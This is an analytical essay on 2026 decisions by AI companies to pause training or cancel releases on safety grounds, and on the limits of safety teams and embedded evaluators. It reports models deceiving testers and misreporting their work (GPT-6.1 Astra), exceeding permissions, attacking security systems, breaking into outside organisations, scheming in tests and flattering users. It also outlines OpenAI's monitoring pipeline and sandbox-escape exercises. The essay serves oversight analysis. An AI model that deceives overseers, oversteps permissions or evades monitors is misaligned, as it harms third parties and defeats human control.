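The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not give alignment teams a veto. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a board committee can delay a release. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Under Google DeepMind's framework, such questions go to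 internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

OpenAI's safety staff have some power to interrupt training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

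Under this rule, the run stops if there is doubt. When executives decide whether to release a model, by contrast, they can usually go ahead on ambiguous evidence unless somebody persuades them not to. But the alarm is designed for a breach in progress, so an alignment team that found signs that a model was concealing its aims would still have to make its case to executives. A formal veto would help most with findings like that, although a company could weaken it by appointing people who would rarely use it.

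### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused work at least three times between July and September 2026, for different reasons. The least known pause is the one most clearly about alignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

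In August OpenAI stopped much more, because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model was skilled enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack. Immediately after the attack, the company suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also admitted that its monitoring hadn't previously covered every training run in which models used tools.

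Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking ability. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted his remark as a sign that Astra was misaligned. OpenAI's own documents don't support that interpretation, since they attribute the slowdown to Astra's hacking ability and the earlier attack, and later call Astra the company's most aligned model to date.

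OpenAI says that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays", but gives no sum. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. With a fixed number of processors, that means doing about 17% less of the monitored work, which over a year is equivalent to stopping it for two months. If the monitoring continues, OpenAI may eventually lose more work to it than to the widely reported two-week pause.

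OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level and explains why the company thought it could release the model anyway. OpenAI would at first limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and automatic monitors would watch for unauthorised actions. The company had also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

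This is a large improvement on a known problem but much weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting security restrictions and then tested it on a situation modelled on a recent failure. OpenAI had just seen, with its long-running model in July, that such tests can miss unfamiliar failures.

The next pause came within three weeks of Astra's release. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found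 several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same period as the suspension. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions these releases in describing the company's "breakneck speed". They didn't contradict the suspension, since those models were already finished, but they meant that customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

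### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the clearest case of alignment tests stopping a release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal testers found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

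The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had been trying to cure "model laziness", in which a model gives up too early. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to bypass deliberate restrictions. Jain acknowledged that the right balance is hard to find. OpenAI gave up the launch of a model that was more capable but worse aligned.

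Commercial and political pressures could explain the decision without any concern for catastrophe. Few businesses want an agent that uses their software without permission and then lies about it, and OpenAI had little room for another scandal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week. These pressures may well have contributed. However, Anthropic launched a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, so a company that thought only about the next quarter might have released the model with a warning.

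The decision also covered only the public release. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that reach users. But for someone worried about loss of control, a deceptive model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, because it could work on its own successors. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and planned to investigate what had gone wrong. Finding the cause is important because simply training the model until it passed the same tests might make it better at hiding its deception instead of making it honest.

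### Anthropic's delays

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's first delay was its longest. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the original Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences, and he is probably right, given how much OpenAI gained from being first. But no particular test result prompted the delay, and the company was then small and had few customers to disappoint.

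In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic restricted it because of what people might do with it, so the decision is better evidence of the company's attitude to misuse than of its response to misalignment.

For part of the summer, Anthropic looked less cautious than OpenAI. In mid-August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that if it followed the safeguards described there, it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models. At the end of the month it announced that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments (sets of simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because pausing some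 environments doesn't necessarily stop a model's training. By the end of August, Anthropic had also searched 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay he announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The pause in general releases is to give Anthropic time to improve its systems for preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model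 training by six weeks*.

Anthropic's use of the six-week pause is more convincing than the pause itself. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. They will stay indefinitely. The company also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and reviewed its training data to improve alignment. It hasn't said how many of the transferred staff will work on alignment.

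Smaller-scale research continues during the pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's complaint about "costly delays", but also notes that Anthropic had kept updating its leading models in the preceding months. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that speed, even with six weeks lost to the delay, the company would get through about as much in a year as it used to in 92 weeks.

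Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a model to help build the next one is weaker still. Suppose the company takes 120 days to develop each model, and each new model lets staff work 25% faster than the previous one. During the wait staff use the old model, so they get as much done in 14 days as they would in 11.2 with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by about three days. Under the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 days. The delay is longer if the new model is a bigger advance, which is when caution is most valuable. Safety work is exempt once Anthropic has approved a model for internal use, so alignment researchers get the better tool up to two weeks before everyone else.

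Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay that raises a company's value this much looks like weak evidence that it will sacrifice money for safety. But the rise may have been due to rumours which, Nolan reports, had spread over the weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed the breakthrough, and some experts doubt it. Either way, Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise when he postponed a training run planned for November.

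### What prompted the delays

Meta also delayed a Muse model, which Mark Zuckerberg attributed in September to safety and security concerns. With that case added, the main delays of 2026 compare as follows:

| Case | What was found, and by whom | Held back | What continued | Cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, April | Hacking skill; company tests | General release, with no end date at first | Access for selected organisations | Sales to everyone else | Yes, for the skill |
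| OpenAI: long-running model, July | Unwanted actions; staff using it | Internal access, temporarily | Other models | Internal use of the model | Company's account |
| OpenAI: training pause, August | Attack, detected by Hugging Face; Astra's hacking skill, in company tests | Some training for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller-scale training | "Great cost and delays" | Yes, for the attack |
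| Anthropic: training environments, August | Risks in some training tasks; company review | Those tasks, for several weeks | Sales of existing models | Research time | Company's account |
| Meta: Muse, by September | Safety and security concerns | A release | Existing products | A later launch | Company's account |
| OpenAI: second pause, September | Unauthorised internet access by a research model; company | Training and tool use of top models, for 11 days | Launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Frontier research time | Company's account |
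| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding permission; company tests | The release, cancelled | Sales of GPT-6 models; training of the base model | The October launch | Company's account |
| Anthropic: next pre-training run, November | No specific finding | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Part of its lead | METR's staff could check |

Only two of these decisions, the July pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, clearly began with a company's own evidence of misalignment. The Hugging Face attack was also a failure of alignment, since nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. But the victim discovered it by noticing an intruder, whereas an alignment team is supposed to find such behaviour before it reaches anyone else's computers.

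It is hard to tell whether a company is acting out of real alarm or public embarrassment, because both follow the same events. OpenAI says its August measures weren't simply a reaction to the attack. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the work as urgent and as preparation for similar advances elsewhere. OpenAI's handling of the long-running model gives this some support, since it restricted the model and published what had happened without an outside victim to pressure it. Google's record is less reassuring, because it disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

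A list of announced delays also misses most of what alignment teams achieve. A team that finds a fault early can get the model retrained without moving the release date, and outsiders would not count that as a delay. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived people in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The advice is publicly known because Anthropic included it in the system card. This kind of influence may be more typical than a cancelled launch.

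In its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This isn't a case of a safety finding delaying or stopping a model, because a perfectly aligned model could do either job if its user asked.

### Releases that went ahead

The best evidence that companies sometimes override their safety staff comes from earlier years. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried its chatbot Bard before release had called it a liar, and that one had begged the company not to launch it. Google's head of AI governance overruled her own team's assessment that Bard wasn't ready, and Google launched it as an experiment. Bard was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the case is mainly useful as evidence of how Google made the decision.

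The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch in May, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before they had finished. One employee said "we basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team said the schedule had been squeezed but the week was long enough to complete the tests. The model turned out not to be dangerous in the ways they were testing for.

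The case most directly relevant to alignment is one that OpenAI documented about its own model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the new version was excessively flattering and agreeable. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI relied on those results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the launch. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

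The experts' objection failed because they had only an impression to set against the other side's data. Early alignment findings will often be impressions too, particularly when the failure is new and nobody has built a test for it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI has improved since then, although by 2026 it had measurements of deception as evidence.

Outsiders learn of overruled objections mainly when somebody leaks them or the company admits to them, so there may be many more. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 makes leaks less likely. Some staff objections are mistaken, though, and a company that accepted every objection would never release anything.

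### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could tell the public when executives overrule a safety finding. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most advanced. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

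METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may then say publicly that it disagrees, without revealing what it removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought a large say over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

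Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Only evaluators in the top tier get employee-like access. In October, METR was the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, was in the lowest tier and reviewed one chapter of a risk report.

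METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up in the same month that Amodei asked Congress to slow the industry down. This was inconvenient for Anthropic, and an evaluator that served the company's interests might have found a reason to delay publication.

The arrangement still excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Excluding architecture may matter a good deal for alignment, since design choices reportedly made Astra's reasoning harder to read. If Anthropic made similar choices, METR might notice that monitoring had got worse but be unable to examine why.

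Six people are also very few for a company of about 5,300. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as its model, have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, he says. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could still do a great deal by choosing a few decisions and tracing each from the test result to the executive who decided.

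OpenAI is further behind. It has promised evaluators similar access and has begun giving it to some. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also did a pilot review of its internal systems and in October reported several weaknesses, including one in its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The White House accord, which Google, Meta and xAI also signed, provides for independent evaluation but can't compel it.

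Even METR can't stop a release or a training run. It can publish its findings, but the company, its customers or a government must decide whether to act. Mowshowitz has the same worry about risk reports and compulsory testing. He supports both but thinks a determined company could game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves.
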